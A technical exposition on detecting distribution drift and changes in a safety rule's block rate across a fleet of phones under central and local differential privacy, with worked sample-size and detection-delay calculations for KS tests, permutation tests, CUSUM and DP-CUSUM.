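The operator compares a current sample with a reference sample collected while the model was known to work. It computes a statistic that tends to be larger the more the two samples differ, and raises an alarm if the statistic exceeds a critical value. The operator chooses the critical value so that, if both samples come from the same distribution, a single comparison has a fixed small probability of a false alarm, often 5%. The probability of at least one false alarm is higher if the test is repeated every day with the same critical value.

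Theorists usually measure a shift by the total variation distance. Canonne and Sun, in *Private Distribution Testing with Heterogeneous Constraints* (2023), define it as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes. For histograms, it is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities in each bin. A distance of 0.1 means that no kind of input has changed in frequency by more than 10 percentage points.

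The theory assumes that the reports are independent, so the two samples should come from different phones. If the same owners appear in both, their habits make the samples more alike than independent samples would be, and the test misses more shifts.

### From an input feature to a report

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max |F_ref(t) − F_cur(t)|, over all values t

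F(t) is the share of devices whose value is at most t. If average confidence was at most 0.8 on 50% of devices at release and is at most 0.8 on 60% now, D is at least 0.10.

In a sample of n phones, one phone can change a cumulative share by at most 1/n, however extreme its value, so D needs little noise under central privacy. Awan and Wang (2022) prove in *Differentially Private Kolmogorov-Smirnov-Type Tests* that Laplace noise of scale 1/(nε) is enough for ε-differential privacy when both samples are of size n and one phone's data affects only one of them. If it can affect both, the noise doubles. With 1,000 phones in each sample and ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.0014, whereas chance alone gives the gap at the median a standard deviation of 0.022.

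Unlike a reported average, D needs no clipping bound C to limit its noise. If the operator clips values at C anyway, the cumulative shares below C stay the same, and clipping hides only changes above C.

Under local privacy, a phone could clip its value to a fixed range and add Laplace noise, but for a score between 0 and 1 at ε = 1, this noise has a standard deviation of 1.4, which is larger than the range itself. The server then compares two heavily blurred distributions. Kent, Berrett and Yu (2026), in *Locally Differentially Private Two-Sample Testing*, simulated a test on reports with this kind of noise. The test was better than their own methods at detecting one broad, smooth change, but worse at detecting a triangular change and a wave-shaped one, probably because the noise smooths out fine detail.

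The alternative is a histogram. The operator divides the range into k bins, and each phone writes a one-hot report, a list of k bits with a 1 for the bin containing its value and 0s elsewhere. With ten equal bins between 0 and 1, a confidence of 0.87 puts the 1 in ninth place. A natural statistic for binned data is the sum, over all bins, of the squared difference between the two samples' shares.

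An operator can compute the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance from binned data by adding up each distribution's shares from one end and taking the largest gap between the running totals. *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning* (Tonguz and Taschin, 2025) gives a formula for binned data that skips the adding up and takes the largest difference in any single bin. If each of the lower five of ten bins gains 2 percentage points and each of the upper five loses 2, this formula gives 0.02, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is 0.10, so a threshold tuned for one measure will not work for the other.

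### A locally private test, step by step

Mun, Kwak and Kim (2024), in *Minimax Optimal Two-Sample Testing under Local Differential Privacy*, and Kent and colleagues both analyse the following procedure, in which each phone reports once:

1. The phone finds its bin and writes its one-hot report.
2. It keeps each bit with probability a = e^(ε/2) / (e^(ε/2) + 1) and flips it otherwise. The exponent is ε/2 because a different value would change two bits, the old bin's and the new one's.
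3. The server computes a statistic U from all pairs of different reports. It counts the bins in which both reports have a 1, and averages this count over pairs within the reference sample, pairs within the current sample, and mixed pairs. U is the first average plus the second, minus twice the third.
4. The server pools the noisy reports, shuffles the labels "reference" and "current" at random, and recomputes U. It does this, say, 999 times.
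5. It raises an alarm if the U from the true labels is among the 50 largest of the 1,000 values.

At ε = 1, a is 0.62. A ten-bin report then contains about four 1s on average, and the bit for the phone's true bin is a 1 only 62% of the time. Still, if the distribution has changed, two reports from the same sample agree slightly more often than two from different samples. If p_j and q_j are the true shares in bin j, the average value of U is

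(2a − 1)² · Σ (p_j − q_j)²

This is zero when nothing has changed. At ε = 1, the factor (2a − 1)² is 0.060, so the noise removes 94% of the signal.

Shuffling the labels in step 4, known as permutation calibration, makes the false-alarm rate reliable despite the noise. If nothing has changed and every phone randomises in the same way, all the noisy reports come from one distribution. The true labels are then one of many equally likely labellings, so the chance that they give one of the 50 largest values out of 1,000 is at most 5%. This holds for any sample size, any number of bins and any ε, and the server needs no formula for the noise. Shuffling is post-processing, so it uses no privacy budget, but the operator must keep the individual noisy reports rather than only their totals. The bins and ε must also be the same in both periods, because a software update that changed ε between them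 could set off the alarm by itself.

Phones could instead add Laplace noise to each bit. Mun and colleagues prove that this method achieves the same theoretical rate, but it detected fewer shifts in their simulations, partly because Laplace noise can take extreme values. A third option is to send a single bin number, usually the true one but sometimes another chosen at random. This worked best with four bins and poorly with many.

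Central privacy needs a different form of permutation, because a trusted server shuffles raw data and the shuffled statistics would lack the noise in the released one. *Sharp Minimax Rates for Smooth Two-Sample Testing under Central Differential Privacy* (Kim, 2026) therefore adds Laplace noise of the same scale to the true statistic and to every shuffled one. To compute the statistic, the server splits each sample in half and subtracts the differences within samples from the differences between them. One person can change the statistic by at most 4, and noise of scale 8/ε is enough for privacy, however many times the server shuffles. However, the server releases only "alarm" or "no alarm", so finding which bins moved would take another release and more of the privacy budget.

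### Asking in two rounds

Kent and colleagues also devised a more sensitive local test in which the question sent to later phones depends on earlier replies. Half of the phones in each sample send noisy one-hot reports, from which the server estimates the difference in each bin's share between the samples. The server sends these estimates to the remaining phones. Each one clips the estimate for its own bin to a narrow range around zero and returns a randomised bit, which is more likely to be "plus" if the estimate is positive and "minus" if it is negative. If the shift is real, bins with positive estimates will tend to be more common in one sample and bins with negative estimates in the other, so the samples' average replies will differ.

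The gain comes from sending one noisy bit instead of k. In simulations with 250 phones per sample and ε = 2, the two-round test with 32 bins did about as well as the one-round test with 16.

This method does not suit drift monitoring well. In the second round, the server queries reference phones about a difference that it can estimate only after the current sample arrives, perhaps months later. Those phones would have to store their old bin numbers until then.

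### The smallest shift that a test can detect

The minimax separation is the smallest shift size at which some test, with its false-alarm probability held at a chosen level, can detect every shift at least that large with a chosen probability. A particular shift may be easier to detect, but no test with the same error probabilities can give this guarantee for a smaller shift size.

Let τ be the sum of the absolute differences between bins, which is twice the total variation distance. The table inverts the separation to give the number of devices needed in each of two equal samples, omitting constant and logarithmic factors. The result for the central model comes from Zhang's thesis, *Statistical Inference in the Differential Privacy Model* (2021), and the results for the local model, which apply for ε up to 1, come from Kent and colleagues.

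| Setting | Devices needed in each sample |
|---|---|
| No privacy | √k/τ² + k^(2/3)/τ^(4/3) |
| Central privacy | the same, plus √k/(τ√ε) + k^(1/3)/(τ^(4/3)·ε^(2/3)) + 1/(τε) |
| Local privacy, one round | k^(3/2)/(τ²ε²) |
| Local privacy, two rounds | k/(τ²ε²) |

Central privacy increases the number of devices a test needs, but the added terms grow more slowly than 1/τ² as the shift τ shrinks. An operator looking for small shifts already needs so many devices that central privacy adds little to the total. One-round local privacy multiplies the leading non-private term by k/ε², where k is the number of bins, however small the shift is. Halving ε quadruples the number of devices needed, and doubling the number of bins nearly triples it. Without privacy, doubling the number of bins increases the leading term by about 40%.

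The dependence on k, the number of bins, also varies with how theorists measure the shift. Mun and colleagues use the square root of the sum of squared differences across bins. By that measure, the smallest detectable shift without privacy is about 1/√n for any number of bins. Under one-round local privacy it is about k^(1/4)/(ε√n), and with two rounds the factor k^(1/4) disappears.

### A ten-bin confidence histogram

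An operator cannot calculate how many phones to enrol from rates without constants, so the following example uses specific numbers. Suppose the operator sets the edges of ten confidence bins so that each bin holds 10% of phones at release. Later, the five low-confidence bins hold 12% each and the five high-confidence bins hold 8% each. The total variation distance is 0.10 and the sum of squared differences is 10 × 0.02² = 0.004. The operator wants a 5% false-alarm probability and a 90% chance of detecting this shift.

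For large samples, the power of the test depends on the ratio

λ = s · 0.004 / (2v/n)

where s is the share of the squared signal that survives the noise and v measures how much one report varies. Standard power calculations for chi-square tests with nine or ten degrees of freedom require λ to be about 20.

- Without privacy, s = 1 and v = 0.1, so λ = 0.02n and the operator needs about 1,000 phones in each sample.
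- Under local privacy at ε = 1, s = 0.060 and v = 0.241, so λ = 0.0005n and the operator needs about 41,000.

The flipped bits make each report vary 2.4 times as much and cut the squared signal by a factor of nearly 17, so the test needs about 40 times as many phones. The rate k/ε² alone gives a multiplier of 10, but for this way of randomising the true multiplier is close to 4k/ε².

The next table adds a smaller shift, a stricter budget and a simple form of central privacy, in which a trusted server adds Laplace noise of scale 2/ε to each bin's count. Each entry is an approximate number of phones per sample.

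| Setting | 2-point change per bin, ε = 1 | 1-point change per bin, ε = 1 | 2-point change per bin, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Central privacy | 1,100 | 4,100 | 3,500 |
| Local privacy, one round | 41,000 | 165,000 | 4.1 million |

A large fleet can afford local privacy at ε = 1. At ε = 0.1, only the largest fleets could use this test.

### Choosing the bins

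Using fewer bins reduces the noise. In the example, the operator could collect only one bit from each phone, recording whether its confidence falls in the lower half of the old range. The share of phones in the lower half rises from 50% to 60%, and randomised response can use the whole ε on that one bit. About 2,500 phones per sample are then enough at ε = 1, rather than 41,000.

The saving depends on guessing the direction of the shift correctly. If scores spread out towards both ends, the share in the lower half may stay at 50%, and then the two-bin test cannot detect the shift, however many phones report. Kim proves part of the lower bound for central privacy using shifts of this kind, which move values within each coarse bin without changing its total.

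The best number of bins balances these two errors. For a single feature with a reasonably smooth distribution (roughly, one whose density has no sudden jumps), Mun and colleagues set the number of bins to the smaller of n^(2/5) and (nε²)^(2/7). With 100,000 phones per sample and ε = 1, that is about 27 bins, compared with 100 without privacy. Central privacy hardly changes the best number of bins. For such a feature, the rate Kim proves matches the rate without privacy as long as ε is at least about 1/√n, which is 0.003 for 100,000 phones.

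Because nobody knows in advance how smooth the data are, Mun and colleagues used four bins per feature in their simulations with continuous data, after finding that this worked reasonably well in most cases. But the number of joint bins grows quickly with the number of features. Five features make 1,024 joint bins, and the test loses more power to local privacy as that number grows.

Testing the features separately avoids this, but misses shifts that change only the relationships between features. The tests must also share the privacy budget. Splitting ε among five features multiplies the number of phones needed by 25, whereas assigning each phone to one feature at random multiplies it by only 5. Kent and colleagues split the sample for the same reason when they test at several levels of detail. A trusted server can avoid both increases. In Kim's version, the server computes the statistic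 at many bin widths, takes the largest after adjusting for chance, and releases one decision.

When a feature such as request length has no natural limit, phones clip any value beyond the last edge into the last bin. This hides changes among those values, just as the clipping bound C does for an average. Mun and colleagues avoid this clipping by mapping all real numbers to the range from 0 to 1 before binning, but the outermost bins still hide changes within them. With their transformation and four bins, the top bin holds everything above 0.67 on the original scale. As with tail counts, the remedy is to add bins further out, which increases the noise under local privacy.

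### Why a critical value from a table fails

Textbook critical values for both kinds of test account for sampling variation but not for the variation that privacy noise adds. For a chi-square test on ten bins with a 5% false-alarm rate, the critical value is 16.9, which assumes that the statistic averages 9 when nothing has changed. Suppose the operator in the example collects locally private reports at ε = 1, corrects the shares for the flipped bits, and computes the usual chi-square statistic. The corrected shares vary about 40 times as much as they would from sampling alone, so the statistic averages about 400 and nearly every test gives a false alarm.

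Central noise does less damage and is easier to overlook. With 1,000 phones per sample and ε = 1, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to about 7.5%. At ε = 0.1, nearly every test gives a false alarm.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test has the same weakness, but it is easy to fix. When nothing has changed and the data are continuous, the distribution of the test statistic D does not depend on the data's distribution. Awan and Wang therefore simulate pairs of samples from any convenient continuous distribution, add the same privacy noise to each simulated D, and take the critical value from the results. Binned values contain ties, which violate the continuity condition, so permutation is a better way to calibrate a binned version.

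*Local Private Hypothesis Testing* (Gaboardi and Rogers, 2017) redesigns chi-square statistics so that they roughly follow a chi-square distribution despite the noise from local privacy. The approximation can fail in small samples. Mun and colleagues tried two-sample versions of two such tests with 500 bins, ε = 0.1 and 500 to 1,500 reports per sample. The false-alarm rates were sometimes well above target and sometimes well below, while a permutation test stayed on target.

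Thresholds from general mathematical bounds are no safer in practice. Kent and colleagues implemented the test of Canonne and Sun, whose fixed threshold is meant only to keep the probabilities of a false alarm and a miss below one third each. The false-alarm rate was irregular until they replaced the threshold with a permutation test. They attribute the irregularity to the threshold rather than the test statistic.

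### A shift that does no harm

Even a correct alarm from these tests need not mean a regression. Suppose that accuracy within each confidence bin has stayed the same. The change in overall accuracy is then

Σ (q_j − p_j) · A_j

where A_j is the model's accuracy in bin j. In the ten-bin example, 10% of phones moved from the upper half to the lower half. If the model is right 95% of the time in every upper bin and 80% in every lower one, overall accuracy falls by 1.5 points. If it is equally accurate in all ten bins, accuracy does not change at all, yet the test raises the same alarm.

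Large fleets make alarms about harmless changes more common. With a million phones per sample, the locally private test at ε = 1 has a 90% chance of detecting a change of just 0.4 percentage points per bin, so a school holiday might trigger it.

The size of the distance also does not indicate how much harm a shift will do. Tonguz and Taschin trained a traffic-light controller on one hour of traffic at an intersection in Utah, then tested it in simulation on altered traffic. They report that a distance of only 0.02 in how vehicles were spread across the directions of travel could lengthen journeys by about 50%. But the controller's performance also varied when they changed only the total number of vehicles, which leaves the distance at zero. Their figures apply to one controller at one intersection, so an operator would need labelled data from its own model to learn which distances matter.

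## Theory of alarms that run day after day

A two-sample test sets the chance of a false alarm for a single comparison. An operator who runs one every morning at the usual 5% level will get a false alarm about once every 20 days. If the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n days is 1 − 0.95^n, which is 79% after 30 days and almost 100% after a year. A stricter level of 0.1% a day delays the first false alarm to 1,000 days on average, but each day's test also misses more real changes.

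Testing each day separately also wastes evidence. If the safety rule blocks slightly too many requests for ten days in a row, the ten days together may be convincing even if no single day is. Sequential change detection, a branch of statistics that grew out of factory quality control, keeps a running total of the evidence and can raise an alarm after any report.

### Run length and delay

Let T be the number of reports that have arrived when the alarm sounds. The average run length is the mean of T when nothing ever changes. The operator requires it to be at least some value γ, such as one million reports. This still allows early false alarms. For most detectors with a fixed threshold, T is roughly exponentially distributed when nothing changes, so an average run length of exactly γ means about a 10% chance of a false alarm within the first tenth of γ and about a 63% chance before γ.

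The detection delay depends on when the change happens and on what the earlier reports looked like. Theorists therefore use the worst-case average detection delay:

WADD = sup over τ of ess sup E_τ[(T − τ)⁺ | X_1, …, X_τ]

Here τ is the number of reports before the change, and (T − τ)⁺ is the delay, counted as zero if the alarm sounded before the change. The formula averages over the reports after the change, but takes the worst case over the time of the change and the reports before it.

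### CUSUM

Suppose that reports follow a distribution f0 before the change and f1 after it, and that the operator knows both. The evidence in one report x is its log-likelihood ratio:

ℓ(x) = log(f1(x) / f0(x))

This is positive if x is more likely after the change than before. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) procedure, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, adds the evidence up:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1}) + ℓ(X_t), with S_0 = 0

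The alarm sounds when S_t reaches the threshold b. Taking the maximum with zero keeps S_t from going negative during a long period without drift and delaying the alarm when drift begins.

A threshold of b = log γ guarantees an average run length of at least γ. The worst-case average delay is then approximately

log γ / I0

where I0, the mean of ℓ(X) after the change, is the average evidence per report. It is also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of f1 from f0. As γ grows, no other detector with the same average run length can improve on this delay by any fixed percentage.

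Suppose the block rate doubles from 1% to 2%. Each report covers one request and records whether the rule blocked it. A blocked request adds log 2 ≈ 0.693 to the score, and any other request subtracts about 0.010. The score therefore tends to rise when the rule blocks more than about 1.4% of requests, and to fall back to zero otherwise. After the doubling, I0 = 0.02 × 0.693 − 0.98 × 0.010 ≈ 0.0039. For γ = one million reports, the threshold is 13.8 and the delay is about 3,500 reports. Over that delay, the rule blocks about 70 requests instead of the usual 35.

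### Adding noise to CUSUM

The time of an alarm can reveal something about the last report before it. Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Sequential Change Detection with Differential Privacy*, prevent this by adding noise in two places. Their procedure, DP-CUSUM, draws one noise value W at the start and adds it to the threshold for the whole run. It also adds fresh noise Z_t to the score at every report. The alarm sounds at the first t for which

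S_t + Z_t ≥ b + W

The system releases only the time of the alarm. Both kinds of noise follow a Laplace distribution of scale 2Δ/ε. The sensitivity Δ is the largest possible difference in evidence between two reports, which is 0.693 + 0.010 ≈ 0.703 in the example.

A detector can consult private data a million times without needing a million shares of the privacy budget. Suppose one report changes so that it carries more evidence, which raises every later score by between 0 and Δ. If W were also larger by Δ, every report that raised no alarm before would still raise none. If the noise on the last report, the one that raised the alarm, were larger by Δ too, the alarm would still sound there. With noise of scale 2Δ/ε, each of these two shifts changes the probability of this outcome by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), so the total factor is at most e^ε, however many quiet reports came first. If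 the changed report carries less evidence, only the noise on the last report has to shift.

This guarantee covers only the alarm time. If the operator also plotted the noisy score on a dashboard, each point would add ε/2 to the privacy loss.

Xie and Zhang prove that the average run length is at least

e^(hb − 2) / (4(b + 1)²), where h = min(ε/(2Δ), 1)

The factor h compares two causes of false alarms, which are scores that are high by chance and added noise. If nothing has changed, the chance that the score without noise is above b at a given report is at most e^(−b). The chance that a single noise value exceeds b shrinks in proportion to e^(−bε/(2Δ)). When ε is at least 2Δ, large noise values are no more common than large chance scores, and h is 1. When ε is smaller, noise causes most false alarms, and the threshold has to rise roughly in proportion to 1/ε.

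For any b above 8·I0, the worst-case average delay is at most

b/I0 + 4Δ√b / (I0^(3/2)·ε) + K

where K is a constant that does not depend on b. When the operator sets b to achieve a given γ, the delay is log γ / (h·I0) to first order. If ε ≥ 2Δ, this is the same as for ordinary CUSUM, so privacy costs nothing to first order. Below that point the bound grows as 1/ε. Xie and Zhang leave open whether any other private detector could do better there.

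### The price in the example

For the doubled block rate, 2Δ is about 1.41. When ε is at least that large, the threshold that guarantees γ = one million is b ≈ 23.6, and the leading delay term b/I0 is about 6,000 reports. At ε = 0.5, the threshold is about 72.6 and the leading term is about 18,500 reports.

So "nothing to first order" still means 6,000 reports rather than 3,500, because the phrase describes a ratio that approaches 1 only slowly as γ grows. Even at γ = one trillion, the guaranteed threshold is about 1.4 times log γ.

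The second term of the delay bound is also large, about 40,000 reports at ε = 1.41 and 196,000 at ε = 0.5, so the theorem does not prove delays of 6,000 and 18,500. There is still good reason to expect those delays. The exact score takes about b/I0 reports to pass the noisy threshold, plus at most a couple of hundred for overshooting. Z_t is positive half of the time, so an alarm normally follows within a few reports after that. The large second term seems to come from the method of proof.

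Smaller changes need less noise because each report provides less evidence. For a rise from 1% to 1.1%, 2Δ is 0.19, so at ε = 0.2 privacy adds no delay to first order. The delay is still about 480,000 reports because I0 is 80 times smaller.

Since γ is measured in reports, not days, larger fleets need a larger γ to cover the same number of days. If 10,000 phones each send one report a day, a million reports take 100 days. A fleet of a million phones needs γ = 100 million for the same 100 days. This raises the delay at ε = 1.41 from 6,000 reports to about 7,300, which the larger fleet sends in about ten minutes.

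### Simulations and the sliding-window detector

Xie and Zhang simulated each setting 10,000 times. In one group of simulations, the data followed a Laplace distribution whose mean rose from 0 to 0.2 or to 0.5. The theoretical critical values of ε for these two shifts are 0.8 and 2. Delays were close to those of ordinary CUSUM when ε was at or above the critical value, and grew when ε was below it, especially for long average run lengths.

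Normally distributed data are harder to protect because an extreme value can carry unlimited evidence, which makes Δ infinite. Xie and Zhang replace Δ with a level that the evidence rarely exceeds, and accept a small probability δ that the protection fails. In their simulations with shifts of 0.1 and 0.5, the critical values of ε were 0.8 and 4.4, and the delays at ε near or above these values were again close to those of CUSUM. These simulations used δ = 0.1, which is far too large for a real system. With δ at one in a million, the critical value for the larger shift is above 10. The guarantee is also weaker than the standard one because it assumes that the protected report comes from f0 or f1, so it may not cover a user with unusual data.

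Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Sequential Change Detection for Multiple Data Streams with Differential Privacy*, avoid this weakness by clipping the evidence in each report to a fixed range, which restores the full guarantee for any data. The range must be wide enough that the clipped evidence still falls on average before the change and rises after it. They also add up the CUSUM scores of several devices. Each report affects only one device's score, so the noise need not grow with the number of devices. In a single run on network traffic from nine household devices, such as doorbells and thermostats, the summed score at ε = 1 crossed the threshold shortly after an attack began. They had fitted f1 to earlier attacks of the same kind.

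The main rival to DP-CUSUM in the simulations was an older method by Cummings, Krehbiel and colleagues (2018), in *Differentially Private Change-Point Detection*. Their detector looks only at the most recent n reports:

1. For each possible starting point in the window, it adds up the evidence from there to the latest report.
2. It takes the largest of these sums, adds Laplace noise of scale 8Δ/ε, and compares the result with a threshold that carries noise of scale 4Δ/ε.
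3. If the sum is above the threshold, it spends the other half of the privacy budget on estimating when the change happened. It adds fresh noise to every sum in the window and reports the starting point with the largest result.

Cummings and colleagues tested the detector on large changes, such as a rate jumping from 20% to 80%. A window of 200 reports was too short, so they used 700. For normally distributed data with a shift of 1, even 700 was too short at ε = 0.5 and ε = 1, and false alarms were frequent. When the detector raised its alarm in the right window, it located the change about as well as a method that had all the data from the start.

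In Xie and Zhang's comparison, also with a window of 700, the older detector had much longer delays at every privacy level, and the gap widened for long average run lengths. A fixed window limits how much evidence can accumulate, whereas CUSUM can keep adding evidence until it raises an alarm. For a Laplace shift of 0.2, 700 reports carry about 13 units of evidence on average. For the doubled block rate, they would carry fewer than 3, which is less than the scale of the noise at ε = 1.

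The comparison is not quite even, because the older detector uses half of its privacy budget for estimating when the change occurred, which DP-CUSUM does not do. Xie and Zhang also swap the older detector's two noise scales in their description, putting the larger one on the threshold, so their version may differ from the original. The limit set by the window applies despite these differences.

### What DP-CUSUM assumes

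The operator needs both distributions. It can estimate f0 from the weeks after release, but it has to guess f1 because the fault has not happened yet. A wrong guess matters less if the real change is larger than expected. In tests on fixed datasets, Cummings and colleagues assumed a rise from 20% to 40% when the real one was from 20% to 80%, and still located the change accurately. A smaller change than expected can go unnoticed. The detector in the example is set for a block rate of 2%. If the rate rises only to 1.3%, the score still tends to fall, so an alarm would come only by chance.

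A fall in the block rate lowers the score, so an operator who wants to detect when a rule stops catching harmful requests needs a second detector. Falls take longer to detect. If the rate halves from 1% to 0.5%, the average evidence is 0.0015 per report, and ordinary CUSUM at γ = one million takes about 8,900 reports, compared with 3,500 for a doubling. Both detectors use the same reports, so their ε values add.

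The theory also assumes that the reports are independent draws from a fixed f0. Real block rates vary with the time of day and the school calendar, and a detector that accumulates evidence will accumulate these ordinary variations too.

The privacy unit is one report. If a phone contributes 100 reports during a run, protecting that phone at the same ε would require noise 100 times as large, unless the operator limits how many reports each phone may send.

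DP-CUSUM computes the exact score from raw reports before adding noise, so users must trust the operator or its protected hardware. *Secure Change-Point Detection for Time Series under Homomorphic Encryption* (Mazzone, Micali and Pronesti, 2026) describes a method that detects changes in mean, variance or frequency without decrypting the data, and is about as accurate as methods that use unencrypted data. As with secure aggregation, the decrypted result would still need noise to be differentially private.

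### The cost of local privacy

If phones randomise their own reports, the server can run ordinary CUSUM on them without adding noise. It can also publish the score every day, because post-processing does not weaken the privacy guarantee. However, each randomised report carries little evidence of drift.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Change Detection with Local Differential Privacy*, analyse a simple version called LDP-CUSUM. Each phone checks whether its observation is more likely under f1 than under f0, writes the answer as a 1 or a 0, and adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε. To first order, the delay is at most

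log γ / (2·TV²·(1 − e^(−ε/2))²)

where TV is the total variation distance between f0 and f1. A doubling of the block rate from 1% to 2% has a TV of only 0.01, and the bound at ε = 1 and γ = one million is about 446,000 reports. Randomised response does better on the same bit. Its average evidence is 0.0000535 per report, which gives a delay of about 258,000.

The table compares the detectors for this change at γ = one million. The last column assumes 10,000 reports a day.

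| Detector | ε | Threshold | Delay in reports | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, no privacy | none | 13.8 | 3,500 | 0.4 |
| DP-CUSUM | 1.41 or more | 23.6 | 6,000 | 0.6 |
| DP-CUSUM | 1 | 34.2 | 8,700 | 0.9 |
| DP-CUSUM | 0.5 | 72.6 | 18,500 | 1.9 |
| CUSUM on randomised response | 1 | 13.8 | 258,000 | 26 |
| CUSUM on randomised response | 0.5 | 13.8 | 1.1 million | 109 |

The last delay is longer than γ itself because log γ is a very cautious threshold when each report carries little evidence. At this threshold, a standard approximation gives ordinary CUSUM an actual average run length of hundreds of millions of reports, and a longer one under local privacy. If the operator lowers the threshold until the average run length is one million, the same approximation gives delays of about 1,800 reports without privacy, 58,000 with randomised response at ε = 1, and 147,000 at ε =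 0.5. Local privacy at ε = 1 then multiplies the delay by about 30 instead of more than 70. Thresholds set by simulation would be more exact, and would probably shorten the delays of DP-CUSUM too.

*Locally private online change point detection* (Berrett and Yu, 2021) proves that when ε is small, any locally private detector needs a delay proportional to 1/ε², even if the server can adapt its queries to earlier replies. Halving ε therefore quadruples the delay, but only doubles the bound for DP-CUSUM.

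Berrett and Yu's own detector does not need to know f0 or f1. In its simplest form, each phone sends a number from a range of length 1 plus Laplace noise of scale 1/ε. After each report, the server tries every earlier moment as a possible time of change and compares the averages before and after it. Up to a constant factor, the delay is

(σ² + 4/ε²) · log(τ/η) / κ²

σ measures the spread of the raw numbers, κ is the change in their mean, and τ is again the number of reports before the change. η is the allowed probability of *ever* raising a false alarm, and limiting this probability is much stricter than requiring a certain average run length. The detector stays within the limit by slowly raising its threshold as reports accumulate, so a later change takes slightly longer to detect. The detector also needs enough reports from before the change to form a reliable average.

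Berrett and Yu's main result applies to concept drift. Each phone holds an input and an answer Y, and the server monitors the average of Y for each kind of input. The phone clips Y, and they show that a low clipping bound can make a change undetectable here too. With one input feature, halving the size of the change multiplies the detection delay by 16, compared with 8 without privacy. In their simulations, which had one change after 5,000 of 10,000 reports, false alarms stayed below the 10% target for every ε from 1 to 6. The method works only if phones know the correct answers or have a good substitute, such as user corrections.

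When the operator has a specific change in mind, a well-chosen bit can work better than a clipped number. In simulations, LDP-CUSUM's noisy bit gave shorter delays than a version in which each phone clips its value and adds Laplace noise. This held at every ε from 0.5 to 2, for changes in mean and in variance. The gap was especially large when only the variance changed, probably because such a change appears mostly in the extreme values that clipping removes. However, part of the gap arose because the server used the likelihood ratio of the raw data for the clipped reports, which is wrong for noisy data.

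A similar choice arises when the operator wants to know when a change began, for instance to match it to a software release. Yadav, Cadir and colleagues (2026) study this for a complete set of locally private reports in *Locally Private Parametric Methods for Change-Point Detection*. For small ε, the best method is for each phone to sort its value into one of two groups and send the group by randomised response. For large ε, more groups work better. The number of reports needed to date the change with a given reliability again grows as 1/ε².

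### Voting on whether anything has changed

These local methods protect one report at a time. If a phone sends a report every day and the total for the year must stay at ε = 1, basic composition leaves ε = 1/365 for each day. With a million phones, a daily count estimated by randomised response at that level has a standard deviation of about 365,000 phones, which makes it useless.

DP-CUSUM avoids this problem because reporting no alarm uses almost none of the privacy budget. However, *Local Differential Privacy for Evolving Data* (Joseph, Ullman and colleagues, 2018) notes that the underlying technique provably has no equivalent in local differential privacy. The paper instead lets phones vote on whether the server's current estimate is out of date, so that they use most of their privacy budget when the population has changed. Some deployed systems have phones reuse stored noisy answers,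 which is a weaker remedy.

In their scheme, called THRESH, each phone collects a number of yes-or-no measurements per period, such as a day:

1. The phone averages its measurements for the day and compares the result with its own average at the time of the last update.
2. If the difference is large, the phone votes "yes" every day. If it is smaller, it votes "yes" only every second, fourth or eighth day, and so on. If it is within the range of chance, it never does.
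3. Every phone sends its vote by randomised response.
4. If the share of "yes" votes is higher than the noise alone would explain, the server calls an update. Each phone then sends a noisy version of its new average, and the server publishes a new estimate.
5. Each phone counts how much budget its "yes" votes and its averages have used. When either count reaches a quarter of ε, the phone sends only random noise for that purpose.

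With simple yes-or-no votes, a small change might lead some phones to vote "yes" every day, but too few to trigger an update, and those phones would use up their privacy budgets. The reduced voting in step 2 solves this problem. The caps in step 5 keep each phone's total privacy loss within ε for the whole period, whatever the data. When the method is used for monitoring, a successful vote serves as an alarm.

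The accuracy guarantee is weaker and requires many phones. For a year of daily votes with ε = 1 and a 5% chance of failure, the formulas of Joseph and colleagues cover up to six changes with a million similar phones, but none with 10,000.

The scheme also requires each phone to detect the change in its own data. With the settings above, a phone needs about 5,000 measurements a day before it can vote on a change of 10 percentage points, and about 500,000 for a change of one point. The scheme could suit a camera or sensor that runs its model thousands of times a day, but it is unsuitable for detecting the doubled block rate because no phone makes enough requests to distinguish 1% from 2%.

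The server also cannot distinguish phones that have used up their privacy budgets from phones that detect no change, so the detector can stop working without any visible sign. Joseph and colleagues suggest extending the vote to estimate how many phones still have budget left.

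## A calculation of false alarms and missed regressions in one fleet

Suppose that 100,000 phones each send one bit a day, which is 1 if the safety rule blocked anything that day and 0 otherwise. On a normal day the rule blocks something on 1% of phones. A faulty update raises this to 2%. Each daily bit has a privacy budget of ε = 1. The calculation assumes that phones behave independently and that the operator knows the normal rate exactly, both of which make monitoring look easier than it is.

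### The whole fleet on one day

On a normal day the true count averages 100,000 × 0.01 = 1,000 phones, with a variance of 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 990. Under central privacy the server adds Laplace noise with scale 1 and variance 2. The released count has a standard deviation of √992 ≈ 31.5, almost all of it from chance variation in the true count.

The operator sets the alarm threshold three standard deviations above the usual average, at 1,000 + 3 × 31.5 = 1,094.5. If the count follows a normal distribution, the probability of a false alarm is 0.00135 per check. After the doubling, the count averages 2,000 with a standard deviation of √(1,960 + 2) = 44.3. The threshold is about 20 standard deviations below this new average, so an alarm on the first day is practically certain.

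Under local privacy, each phone uses randomised response, sending its true bit with probability p = 0.731. If θ is the true rate, the share of phones that send a 1 is

r = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)·θ = 0.269 + 0.462·θ

This share is 27.36% on a normal day and 27.82% after the doubling, a rise of 0.46 percentage points. The number of 1s has a standard deviation of √(100,000 × 0.2736 × 0.7264) = 141. The server divides by 0.462 to undo the distortion, which raises the standard deviation of the estimated count to 305 phones.

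The threshold is then 1,000 + 3 × 305 = 1,915. After the doubling, the estimate averages 2,000 with a standard deviation of 307. The threshold is 0.28 standard deviations below that average, so the probability of an alarm on the first day is 0.61.

### A segment of 1,000 phones

A fault may affect only one phone model or one language, so operators also want to monitor segments. The table shows the same calculation for a segment of 1,000 phones.

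| | Fleet, central | Fleet, local | Segment, central | Segment, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal count | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 31.5 | 305 | 3.4 | 30.5 |
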